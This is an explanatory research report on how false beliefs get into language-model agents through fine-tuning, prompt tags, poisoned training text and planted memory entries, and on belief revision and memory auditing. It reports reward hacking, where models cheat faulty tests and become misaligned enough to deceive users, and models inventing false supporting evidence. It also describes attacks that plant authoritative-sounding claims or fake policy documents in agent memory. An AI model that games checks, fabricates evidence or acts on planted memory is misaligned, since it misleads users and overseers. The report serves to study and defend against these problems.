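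In a stricter version of the test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any difference at all between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes on these and on other claims they hadn't implanted, always holding back one topic for testing. The results with synthetic documents depended on how plausible the claim was.

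| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in 3 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly yes |
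| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly yes |

Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that difference.

### Why documents often work, and where they fail

The variety of the documents seems to matter a lot. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents carried over to related tasks better than training on paraphrases of the same description. In a textbook or a news story, the false temperature appears alongside ovens, recipes and safety rules, so the model learns to use it in those settings, which a single edited sentence doesn't teach it to do.

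Claims that contradict basic knowledge are more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. A model has read about gravity in many other texts, and training on 40,000 documents doesn't remove what it learned from them. The cake temperature contradicts much less of what the model has learned, and the backup schedule contradicts none of it. The schedule resembles the events after the end of the training data, which were the hardest to detect with the probe.

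A false belief can also pass these tests without replacing the old one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) worked with reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's automatic checks without doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can become broadly misaligned and, for example, deceive users or help with harmful requests. Earlier research found that a line in the training prompt saying that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea before that training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents.

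Training Llama 3.3 70B on the documents worked by the usual measures. The model approved of reward hacking, kept to this view in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems whose faulty tests it could pass by cheating. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Unlike the documents, the line in the prompt did prevent the problem.

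So the old link between cheating and bad behaviour still shaped what the model learned next, whatever the model said about it. When the researchers used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, that link did shape what the model learned in later training. Adding an association may be easier than removing one. The study used one model and one set of tasks. "Reward hacking is acceptable" is also partly a value judgement, so a belief about a plain fact might behave differently.

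A model trained to hold a belief may still only be role-playing it, as it may when the belief comes from a note in its prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that training on synthetic documents doesn't rule this out, because researchers have to test for the trained belief with much the same methods as for any other. The model's use of the inverse cube law did look like role-play, since it dropped the law as soon as its task changed from solving problems to finding errors.

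### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic documents require a new round of training for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever an operator wrote in a special tag in its prompt. They generated about ten thousand false facts with matching documents, and trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, each preceded by its fact in the tag. They then filled the tag with facts that the model had never seen.

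An answer counted as belief if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts from the same generator as the training facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These figures may include some answers that name the prompt, since an appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. With facts from two public datasets, the rate rose only from about 0.16 to 0.6.

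Despite the low starting point, the original model did go along with some of the false facts, but it almost always said where they came from. So the training partly taught the model to leave out the source. That's useful for an experiment on false beliefs, but it would be a bad habit in the backup assistant, because "According to my notes, backups run weekly" at least tells the employee what to check.

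The trained models also made up support for what they had read. When a prompt included the claim that Tom Hanks had retired from acting to concentrate on his pottery business in Maine, the model added the names of the studio and the town. Given a fictitious economic theorem, a Llama model trained the same way invented a handbook that had codified it and a rise in American GDP that had confirmed it. Other answers described the true account as outdated. This is the same behaviour as the assistant's invented reasons for weekly backups, but with false evidence as well as plausible arguments.

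The belief was less firm than in models trained separately on documents about each fact. The models gave way more often when a user twice insisted that reliable sources said otherwise, and they did worse on questions that took the truth for granted.

To check whether the model privately treated the facts as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, these words came up much more when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they came up no more for false facts than for true ones. This is better evidence than the answers alone because the training had rewarded text, not activations, but it covers only one sign of disbelief.

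Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose further, and on some tests it came close to the rate for separate training. But the researchers warn that they had trained the model on their own measure of belief, so it might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. They tried to limit this problem by testing with other kinds of questions.

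The results for the 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to the much stronger models that companies use as agents. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B went along with new facts about 90 per cent of the time, but it did so without naming the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that most of its belief was just following the tag.

### Falsehoods repeated in later training

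A model's weights can change without anyone deliberately editing a fact, because developers often keep training a model on new text to keep it up to date. Some of that text is wrong. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied the effect of such text on small Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took well-known facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, and wrote false versions in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and academic papers. They then continued training the models on 52 of these facts, varying the share of false text.

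They measured belief by comparing the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gives to each answer:

$$\Delta LL = LL(\text{correct}) - LL(\text{incorrect})$$

A positive value means the model favours the truth, and a negative one means it favours the falsehood. The models' actual answers also switched to the falsehood more often as the share of false text rose. With 10 per cent false text, the models gave the false answer 21 to 28 per cent of the time. With 50 per cent, most models gave it more than 60 per cent of the time, and with 90 or 100 per cent, they gave it 79 to 91 per cent of the time. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted best, and the largest one did worst when nearly all the text was false.

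As the share of false text increased, the models replaced one definite answer with another, much as an agent does when somebody edits its notes. They didn't become more hesitant. The 3-billion-parameter model gave ambiguous answers 35 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the text was false, and 15 per cent of the time when all of it was false.

In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, false versions of a few dozen facts made up at least a tenth of the training text. That is far more than the minimal exposure they say can shift beliefs, and very different from a single false web page among billions. Some of the text also wasn't clearly false, since some documents claiming that hockey players hit a ball were about street hockey, where they often do.

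The form of the prompt also mattered. In the hockey example, the model switched to "ball" at 10 per cent false text when completing a sentence, but only at 100 per cent when answering a direct question. This is one example in small models, but it fits the results for edited models, where the prompt also affects whether the old belief seems to be gone.

### The editor's dilemma

Shallow and deep edits to a model's weights both have drawbacks. After a shallow edit, the old belief can return in a multiple-choice question, in a related task, or when the prompt contains an old document.

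A deep edit holds up better against objections, including good ones. All the claims in Slocum and colleagues' main tests were false, so the opponent who argued with the trained models was right. Belief depth measures how widely a model uses a claim and how firmly it keeps to it. A true correction and a planted falsehood can both score highly, and the model will defend either without mentioning that anyone put it there. If somebody trained "backups run weekly" into the assistant this way, it might answer an employee's objection by citing a company policy that never existed. If the company later changed its actual schedule, the developers would have to remove a belief they had worked to make firm.

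The change does leave a mark outside the answers, if somebody has kept the original model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web pages:

$$\delta = h^{\text{finetuned}} - h^{\text{original}}$$

For a model trained on false baking facts, this difference pointed to words such as "culinary", even though the pages had nothing to do with food. An AI investigator with access to such differences was more than 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than one that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model then learned the intended material less well. The traces also show only the topic of the training, so a model trained on correct baking temperatures could show the same ones.

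A note in the prompt is the shallowest edit, since it changes no weights. This is an advantage for a fact that may change next month, because the next correction won't have to overcome a belief that training has strengthened.

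## What would sound belief revision require of an agent?

When the administrator restores "nightly" on Thursday, the assistant should drop the seven-day figure, keep the line about the insurer, and keep the advice to clients only if the contracts still support it. Long before language models existed, philosophers described how to revise beliefs rationally in cases like this, and computer scientists built programs that store the reasons for each belief.

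### Giving up as little as possible

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, set out what became the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$, which also contains everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three ways to change the set. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer implies it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it. In symbols, expansion and revision are

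$$K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\}), \qquad K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

where $\mathrm{Cn}$ stands for all the logical consequences of a set, $\div$ for contraction and $\neg p$ for "not $p$". To accept "backups run nightly", the assistant first gives up whatever rules it out, such as "backups run weekly", and then adds the new sentence.

Contraction, or giving up beliefs, is the hard part because there is usually more than one way to do it. Suppose the assistant believes that a disk failure can destroy seven days' work, and that with nightly backups a failure destroys at most one day's work. It can't keep both beliefs once it accepts that backups run nightly, and logic alone doesn't settle which to drop. AGM theory ranks beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the assistant would drop the seven-day figure.

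The advice that clients keep their own copies is a harder case, because it is consistent with any backup schedule. A reasoner that gives up as little as possible might therefore keep the advice, even if its only support was the belief that backups are weekly. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) repeats an example from Gärdenfors about someone who believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, a person who stops believing that it is raining should also stop believing that he is wearing it. AGM theory can produce this result, but only if the entrenchment ordering already reflects Oscar's reasons.

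A variant of the theory uses a belief base, which contains only the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently. The reasoner derives its other beliefs from the base and loses them when their support is removed. Two assistants with the same beliefs can therefore respond differently to a correction. One stores "backups run weekly" and "a disk failure can destroy seven days' work" as separate entries, while the other stores the schedule and a rule for calculating the loss. When the schedule is corrected, the first assistant keeps the seven-day figure and the second calculates a new one. A memory system that saves its conclusions as ordinary entries turns them into basic beliefs, so they remain after their sources are corrected or removed.

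The most disputed AGM rule, recovery, requires that a reasoner who gives up a belief and later regains it also regains every other belief lost with it. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later tells the reader that she did have a child, the reader shouldn't automatically go back to believing in a son and a daughter, because that detail came from the novel. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to remember where each belief came from.

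The agent also needs to distinguish between an old belief that was mistaken and a change in the world. If the company ran weekly backups until Thursday and then switched, the seven-day figure was correct for a disk that failed on Tuesday. Logicians call this case updating and handle it by attaching a time to each sentence.

### A program that stores its reasons

Doyle's truth maintenance system, from 1979, stores reasons directly. Each reason has the form $(I, O, c)$. The program believes the conclusion $c$ if it believes everything in the list $I$ and nothing in the list $O$. The assistant's notes might look like this:

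| Must be believed ($I$) | Must not be believed ($O$) | Conclusion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| The file says "weekly" | The log shows nightly copies | Backups run weekly |
| Backups run weekly | – | A disk failure can destroy seven days' work |
| Backups run weekly | – | Clients should keep the week's orders |
| The contracts require clients to keep copies | – | Clients should keep the week's orders |

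On Thursday the administrator adds "the log shows nightly copies". The first reason no longer holds, so the program drops "backups run weekly" and the seven-day figure that depended on it. It keeps the advice to clients because the contracts still support it. The program therefore drops exactly the conclusions that have lost all their support.

Every belief also needs a chain of reasons that doesn't run in a circle. Suppose the assistant once argued that backups must run weekly because a failure can destroy seven days' work, and the system stored that argument as a reason. The two claims now support each other. Once the file's "weekly" no longer counts, neither claim has any other support, so the program drops both. This rule would help an agent that treats its own earlier arguments as evidence.

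The program doesn't understand the sentences, so something else has to tell it that "nightly" and "weekly" conflict. It can then trace the arguments behind the conflict and give up one of the assumptions they rest on, but it can only follow links that someone has recorded.

Gärdenfors objected that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that people rarely have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors hadn't calculated how much computation this would take. With simple reasons (those with an empty list $O$), update time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Revising by entrenchment can take exponentially long, and somebody also has to keep the ordering up to date. Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also pointed out that people often forget their reasons and keep beliefs after the evidence has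 gone, but Doyle answered that a useful program needn't reason as people do.

For a language model agent, recording the right reasons probably takes the most effort. The partial links in the experiments by Chae and colleagues suggest that a model can do this reasonably well if the system prompts it for reasons when storing each conclusion.

### Taking one source back out

Doyle's program either believes a sentence or doesn't. Degrees of belief can be withdrawn in much the same way if the store keeps each source's contribution. A source's likelihood ratio is how many times likelier it is to make a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that backups run weekly. A monitoring page with a ratio of 9:1 says that they do, and so does a colleague with a ratio of 4:1. If the two are independent, the ratios multiply:

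$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{4}{1} = \frac{36}{1}, \qquad \frac{36}{36+1} \approx 97\%$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds are $2.20 + 1.39 \approx 3.58$. Then the administrator discovers that the page was showing a different server. The assistant subtracts 2.20, which leaves log-odds of 1.39. This corresponds to odds of 4:1, so its confidence falls to 80 per cent.

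An assistant that had stored only "backups run weekly" couldn't make this correction. Storing "97 per cent sure" wouldn't help either, because one strong source or a dozen weak ones could have produced that figure. The assistant also has to record whether its sources are independent. If the colleague got the claim from the monitoring page, the remark added no evidence, and confidence should be 50 per cent once the page is withdrawn.

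### Several hypotheses instead of one conclusion

BeliefMem, a memory system by Liao and colleagues, stores several possible conclusions about the same thing. A language model reads each new conversation, picks out the conclusions it supports, and gives each a strength. A new conclusion starts with a strength between 0.7 and 0.9. When a later observation supports the same conclusion with strength $\Delta$, the stored strength $p$ becomes

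$$p' = \min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\bigr)$$

If "nightly" starts at strength 0.8 and a second remark supports it with strength 0.7, its strength rises to $1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.94$. If a remark supports a rival conclusion instead, the system cuts the old conclusion's strength to 0.25 and archives the previous value. When the agent looks up the backup schedule, it gets the candidates and their strengths.

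This would help with the edited note, since an assistant that sees both "weekly" and "nightly" has a reason to open the log. But the cut to 0.25 is crude, because one mistaken remark about weekly backups would rank "weekly" first whether the confidence in "nightly" had been 0.7 or 0.99. The update also has no step for withdrawing a single observation.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. On ALFWorld the agent completed 59.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 54.0 per cent for the best rival memory and 22.4 per cent with no memory. On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o mini, the agent's answers scored 42.4 for word overlap with the correct ones. The memory product mem0 scored 35.2 when the researchers ran it and 41.0 according to its developers, so BeliefMem's advantage on LoCoMo may be small.

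When the researchers kept only the likeliest conclusion, success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7 per cent. It was 51.8 per cent when they kept all the candidates but hid their strengths, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from seeing the alternatives at all. The comparison probably exaggerates that benefit, because mem0, which also stores single conclusions, reached 39.8 per cent.

Liao and colleagues tested correction by choosing 102 badly wrong memories and giving the system ten more observations about each, a random mixture of correct and misleading ones. BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stores single conclusions. A language model estimates the strength of each conclusion, and the researchers warn that these estimates aren't calibrated probabilities.

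### Trust limited by the source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory called Nous that keeps a full probability distribution for each attribute. If an attribute has $n$ possible values, an observation with reliability $r$ multiplies the odds of the value it reports, against any one rival, by

$$\frac{r\,(n-1)}{1-r}$$

With only "nightly" and "weekly" to choose from, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give the ratios of 9:1 and 4:1 in the example above.

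The Bayesian method did not help at first. When Singh replaced it with a rule that keeps the latest value, a judging model accepted 72.5 per cent of answers to 385 LoCoMo questions, up from 69.6 per cent, and word overlap barely changed. The benchmark contains few contradictions between good and bad sources, and Nous was giving every observation the same reliability. In a simulation with many contradictions, the Bayesian method still did slightly worse than keeping the latest value when every source was given the same reliability (67 against 74 per cent). When Singh supplied each source's true reliability, the Bayesian method got everything right.

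Singh then had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, with "I think" lowering the estimate and "confirmed" raising it. In 48 scenarios where firmly worded statements were usually true, Nous always found the current value. Keeping the latest value was right in 67 per cent of cases, and a language model that read all the statements in order was right in 90 per cent. In 12 more scenarios, the true statement was hedged and the false one was firm, and Nous got all of them wrong. The method also needs the original wording, because consolidation tends to remove hedges.

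An attacker can choose firm wording, of course. Planted claims in an authoritative style received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore added a limit based on where the claim came from:

$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content})$$

Capping a claim at the level of its source prevents confident wording from raising it any higher. In simulations, four trusted statements established a belief, and up to 50 false statements from a source at level 0.2 then contradicted it. The false statements never overturned the belief in the capped version. They always overturned it in a memory that kept the latest value, and ten were enough to overturn a majority vote.

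The formula produces this result because, with two possible values, a reliability of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1:4, so every false report of "weekly" makes Nous more confident in "nightly". This is a strange way to treat a source that is merely unverified, since Nous would ignore the source only if its reliability were set to 0.5. The protection also depends on the number of possible values. With ten possible schedules, the same formula favours the false claim over any one rival by 2.25:1, so enough false claims could change Nous's belief.

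Singh reports two further weaknesses. When the false claim passed through a trusted tool, the attack succeeded every time unless the system traced the claim back to its original source. Singh simulated this tracing but left building it to future work. The cap also blocks honest corrections. When a truthful source had a level of only 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent on average. All the levels were set by hand in artificial tests. The cap also would not protect the backup note from anyone who edits the stored belief directly, because such an edit never passes through the formula.

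### A visible trail of evidence

The Belief Engine, by Yang and colleagues, was designed for simulated debates, where it shows which arguments changed an agent's position. A language model breaks each message into separate claims for or against a proposition. The system scores how strong each claim is, from 0 to 1, and sets aside near-duplicates, keeping only the strongest version active. It then adds up the active claims:

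$$L = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{active}} p_i \ln(1 + s_i \gamma_i), \qquad S = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-L}} - 1$$

Here $p_i$ is $+1$ for a supporting claim and $-1$ for an opposing one, and $s_i$ is its strength. The weight $\gamma_i$ has one setting for the arguments an agent starts with ("anchoring") and another for those it receives later ("uptake"). The result $S$ runs from $-1$ (firmly against) to $+1$ (firmly in favour), and the system tells the language model to argue from that position.

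Suppose one claim of strength 0.8 supports the proposition that backups run weekly, another of strength 0.5 opposes it, and all weights are 1. The odds are $1.8/1.5 = 1.2$, and $S$ is about 0.09. If an operator deactivates the supporting claim, the system recalculates from the opposing claim alone, and $S$ falls to $-0.2$. The deactivated claim stays on record, so anyone can see why the position changed.

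That is close to the withdrawal in the log-odds example, but the Belief Engine's weights are less suitable for facts. With settings no higher than 1, a single claim can at most double the odds, so last night's log would count for no more than a good argument. One of the two ways of scoring strength uses a program trained on people's ratings of argument quality, and a well-argued claim can be false. The Belief Engine also follows one proposition at a time, so it wouldn't find the seven-day figure.

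In debates about compulsory voting, the two uptake settings worked as intended. An agent running on GPT-4o mini started at about $+0.93$ and, after 15 rounds of counterarguments, ended at $+0.81$ with low uptake and $-0.49$ with high uptake. These runs used an earlier version of the update. Yang and colleagues also replayed the evidence that 2,495 people had received in real online discussions and predicted their final opinions. The typical error was 0.466 on the scale from $-1$ to $+1$, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind. For the 542 people who had moved in the direction of the evidence, the error was 0.395, compared with 0.718 from assuming no change, but the researchers could identify this group only after seeing the outcome.

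The system makes the agents' positions follow the formula, so the results don't show how a language model would revise its beliefs on its own.

### Training a model to revise

Models can revise their beliefs badly on their own. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B about its opponent's cards during poker games and compared its answers with exact calculations. The model changed its beliefs three to six times as much as it should have, and the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). These results come from one older model playing one game.

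Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tried to train the skill directly, using two kinds of puzzle in which a program can work out exactly what a model should believe. In the first, a hidden rule decides whether a set of three numbers gets a "yes" or a "no", and after each example the model lists every rule on a given list that still fits. In the second, the model lists the faults that could explain a series of readings from an electrical circuit.

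The tests check for three errors: changing the list when new evidence adds nothing, failing to change it after a correction, and changing it in response to irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority. The correction test is much like the backup case, because the model has to restore possibilities it had ruled out because of a false report.

During training, the model received a reward for the overlap between its list $\hat S$ and the correct list $S^*$:

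$$R = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S \cup S^*|}$$

If three rules still fit and the model lists two of them plus a wrong one, it scores $2/4 = 0.5$. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed on the number puzzles. A case counts as a failure if any of three attempts goes wrong, which raises all the rates.

| Version of the model | Changes without reason | Misses a correction | Gives in to pressure |
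|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Untrained, with detailed instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Trained on number puzzles | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained on circuit puzzles | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

Instructions didn't reliably help, but training cut failure rates by an average of 70.9 per cent across two models and both kinds of puzzle. The average fall was about 87 per cent on the kind of puzzle a model had trained on and 55 per cent on the other kind. The fall on the other kind is more encouraging, because Park and colleagues' training on withdrawn evidence had hardly carried over to other tasks. The models also learned to resist irrelevant pressure, even though their training included no examples of it. Their scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge stayed about the same.

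Part of the problem seems to be how models turn what they have worked out into an answer. When asked to rank the possibilities, untrained models sometimes put a correct one first and then left it off their list. Adding the average difference between trained and untrained activations to an untrained model's activations reduced failures by 46.1 per cent without changing its weights.

The puzzles are much tidier than an agent's work because they list every possible answer, label every correction, and include only irrelevant appeals to authority. In a company, "I'm the administrator, and I've checked the log" is good evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to filter out such remarks could become less responsive to legitimate feedback. The researchers also trained only small models. In a pilot with number puzzles and irrelevant remarks, three larger models, including GPT-5.2,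 made errors in 20 to 47 per cent of cases.

### Whether a model has beliefs that fit the theory

AGM theory assumes that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no person or machine does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi answers that the theory's belief set contains what a reasoner is committed to believing. On this view, an assistant that says "nightly" and also warns of losing seven days' work has failed to meet its commitments, and the theory describes what it should have done.

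*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) questions whether language models have a single set of beliefs. A model learns from text by many authors, so it may express the beliefs of whichever author the context suggests. An edit to its weights might then change the beliefs it expresses as one author but not as the others. Or the model may be more like a database, in which case the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions. Even if a model has beliefs, its training may never have taught it to revise them, because it learned to predict words in a fixed collection of text.

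It is also unclear whether an edit should change a model's word probabilities or its stated confidence. If an edit raises the probability of "weekly" from 80 to 95 per cent, the model may still write that it is 80 per cent sure.

Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world. In that world, for example, studying at a school of architecture makes someone more likely to be an architect. The researchers could then calculate exactly how each edit should change related beliefs. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

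These objections are strongest for beliefs stored in the model's weights. External memory is an explicit, finite list of sentences, much like a belief base, and a program can attach reasons and sources to each one. But the agent still needs a language model to extract claims, notice conflicts and draw conclusions, and errors can occur at each step.

A correct new fact may not determine what else an agent should believe. If the assistant learns only that backups do not run weekly, it can't tell whether they run nightly, hourly or not at all. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, without learning which country they share. The reasonable conclusion depends on everything else the model believes, which researchers seldom check. Working out every consequence also takes time that an agent could spend on its task.

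### Who sets the reliability, and who decides what is true

The likelihood ratios of 9:1 and 4:1 were given, but a real agent would have to estimate them. A company could keep a record of how often each source is right, but only for claims that somebody has checked. New sources would have no record, and a source that is reliable about servers might be unreliable about contracts.

In standard AGM revision, the reasoner always accepts the new sentence, whatever its source. With the backup note, such a reasoner would accept the false "weekly" as readily as the later correction. Logicians have developed versions in which the reasoner accepts only credible sentences, but someone still has to decide which sentences are credible. Hase and colleagues point to the same conflict in language models. Developers want a model to accept any correction they make but reject falsehoods from untrustworthy users.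 The usual tests of editing methods provide a sentence without a source and don't specify which response is right. Most of them also replace a true answer with a false one, although earlier work by Hase found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than introducing new ones.

Some claims can't be settled. One dataset for testing edits labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, but the answer depends on what counts as an essential expense. The backup schedule is easier to settle, because the server either made a copy last night or it didn't. That leaves the question of whose corrections the assistant should accept without checking. If it accepts every correction from the administrator, anyone who gets into the administrator's account can change its beliefs. If it always asks for evidence, it will sometimes resist an administrator who is right, as Nous did with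 honest corrections from sources it had ranked too low.

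## How can operators find and repair a contaminated belief?

An employee who doubts the weekly schedule will probably first ask the assistant "Are you sure?" or "Why do you think so?" Both questions only check the belief against the current prompt, so the assistant would reply the same way if the note had always said "weekly".

### What questions can still reveal

Questions show what the agent currently believes, as long as they go beyond the suspected fact. Asking "How much work could we lose tonight?" may bring up the seven-day figure even after somebody has restored "nightly". Asking the agent to quote the note it relied on also helps, because the administrator can then look up that note and its date.

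The agent may not mention a memory that influenced it. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a memory tool for programming agents that therefore adds a separate review after each run. The reviewer gives each memory that the tool supplied for that run one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it changed what the agent did, it didn't apply, or it had no visible effect. The tool labels these findings "audit-found" and those from the agent's own citations "self-reported". The reviewer works from the text of the exchange, so it could miss an influence that left no trace there.

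Operators can read the agent's memory store and compare it with what the agent's search returns. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of how well memory systems preserve facts about simulated users, uses this comparison to separate two faults. If the right fact is missing from the store, the system failed to write or keep it. If the fact is there but the search doesn't return it, the fault is in retrieval, and rewriting the stored fact won't help. But a store without recorded provenance shows only current values. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that without provenance, finding the record behind a past action is guesswork.

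Asking the agent to test a belief is often more useful than asking how sure it is. In October 2026, *Is this machine playing?* described 13 agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, that each spent 30 hours on a simulated island without an assigned task. Their sessions restarted every hour, and only their files carried over. One agent had recorded as fact that a rock couldn't be placed, then tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Another rechecked measurements that its notes called verified and found that the simulation ran at about 62 ticks a second instead of 600. A third had recorded a juggling success. When a longer attempt produced 50 rounds in 2.4 seconds, it noticed that a single throw takes 2.6 seconds to come down and corrected the record.

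These agents could repeat the measurement in question. The backup assistant can do the same if it has access to the server, so "Open last night's log and tell me what it shows" is a better request than "Are you sure?"

### Removing a note and comparing behaviour

Other false beliefs on the island lasted. According to one agent's notes, placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and the agent should throw them instead. The researchers copied the agent and erased every mention of this belief from the copy's memory files. They then gave both versions four one-hour tasks, with five runs of each. The edited copy built significantly taller towers.

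They also removed two true notes. One agent had learned that throwing the rock hard enough produces new blocks. Without that note, it built an average of two five-block towers, down from six, and its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. Another agent had learned to throw blocks while jumping. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point, but in a different task it got more objects onto that point, probably because it went back to placing them by hand. A better score after a removal therefore doesn't prove that the note was false, so the administrator still has to check the claim.

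The researchers already suspected particular entries from reading these agents' files, so the experiment confirms causes rather than finding unknown ones. All five runs also tested the same set of notes, so they don't show how common such errors are. Removing notes also can't reveal a missing one. For example, one agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms, and it never got onto one.

To find an unknown cause, an operator can remove the entries one at a time. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in a different paper called *MemAudit*, score each memory $m$ by

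$$I(m) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-m})$$

where $q$ is the question that went wrong, $y$ is the answer the agent gave, $y_{-m}$ is its answer when it runs again without $m$, and $h$ measures how harmful an answer is. For the backup question, $h$ could be 1 for "weekly" and 0 for anything else. Answers vary from run to run, so it is safer to repeat each version and compare averages. If the assistant says "weekly" in 19 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

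Tan and colleagues combined this score with another that flags entries contradicting similar ones, then deleted the highest-ranked memories. They tested the method on stores in which 15 or 20 per cent of the entries were an attacker's. Before the deletion, the attack succeeded in 50 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task. Afterwards, it succeeded in 10 per cent of cases in one of the six combinations of model and task, and never in the other five. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the success rate at 49 to 87 per cent, and deleting the most frequently retrieved ones left it at 52 to 77 per cent. An operator who deletes whatever the agent reads most often will therefore probably miss the entries causing the problem.

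*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test on groups of agents that write reports from a shared store. In its scenarios, a planted document that looks like company policy leads the agents to include customer identifiers that the reports shouldn't contain. The test removes the most frequently retrieved entry first and runs the agents several times. If most runs still contain the violation, it restores that entry and repeats the process with the next one.

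The violation recurred in 24 of 25 attack scenarios, and the test found the planted document in 21 of those. In the other three, a model kept adding patient identifiers after the removal, apparently because of clinical vocabulary that had built up over earlier sessions. The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because the test stops immediately if the agents commit no violation.

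Diagnosis from the logs did much worse. For 64 failures caused by a planted document, one existing method wrongly identified the model as the cause every time, another did so half the time, and a third was inconclusive every time. A company that relied on such a diagnosis might retrain the model and leave the document in place.

Both removal methods need a way to recognise a wrong answer. A program can detect a forbidden customer number, but somebody has to check the server before the program can flag "weekly" as wrong.

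Testing entries one by one also fails if several of them support the same error. Chae and colleagues give the example of a conclusion that needs any two of four facts when three of them are true. Removing any one of the three still leaves the two that the conclusion needs, so each appears irrelevant. Similarly, if the administrator of the backup store removes only "backups run weekly", the assistant can still infer a weekly schedule from the seven-day figure. If only the seven-day figure is removed, the entry stating the schedule remains.

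The number of runs grows quickly when operators test combinations of notes. A store of 20 notes has 20 single removals, 190 pairs and more than a million possible subsets, and each needs several runs. Testing each note alone in an otherwise empty memory takes fewer runs. Either of the two lines would then produce "weekly" by itself. This method would still miss an error that arises only when the agent reads two notes together.

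### Deleting every copy

Deleting the false entry may not be enough, because the system may have copied the claim into a summary. The claim may also remain in a cache, which stores recent results for reuse, or in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and lets the search find similar texts.

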